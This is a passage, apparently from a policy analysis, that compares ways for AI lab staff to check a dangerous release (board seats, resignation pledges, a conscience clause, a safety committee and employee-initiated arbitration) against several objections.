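| Board seats | Does not answer it | Partly, since other directors can outvote staff | Does not answer it | Little sign of an effect |
| Resignation pledge | Partly, since only willing people sign | Mostly answers it, since people withhold only their own work | Answers it, since no union has to agree | Makes it worse |

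The conscience clause answers the objections best, but the lab can still keep the contract and the customer. The safety committee could do more to prevent a dangerous release, though its effectiveness depends on whom the staff elect.

Letting any 25 employees bring a case is a small change that would make arbitration less vulnerable to the objections about shares and jobs. A worried minority would not need the support of colleagues who wanted a faster release or a better pay offer. The arbitrator could dismiss weak complaints within two days, so they would not delay a release for long.
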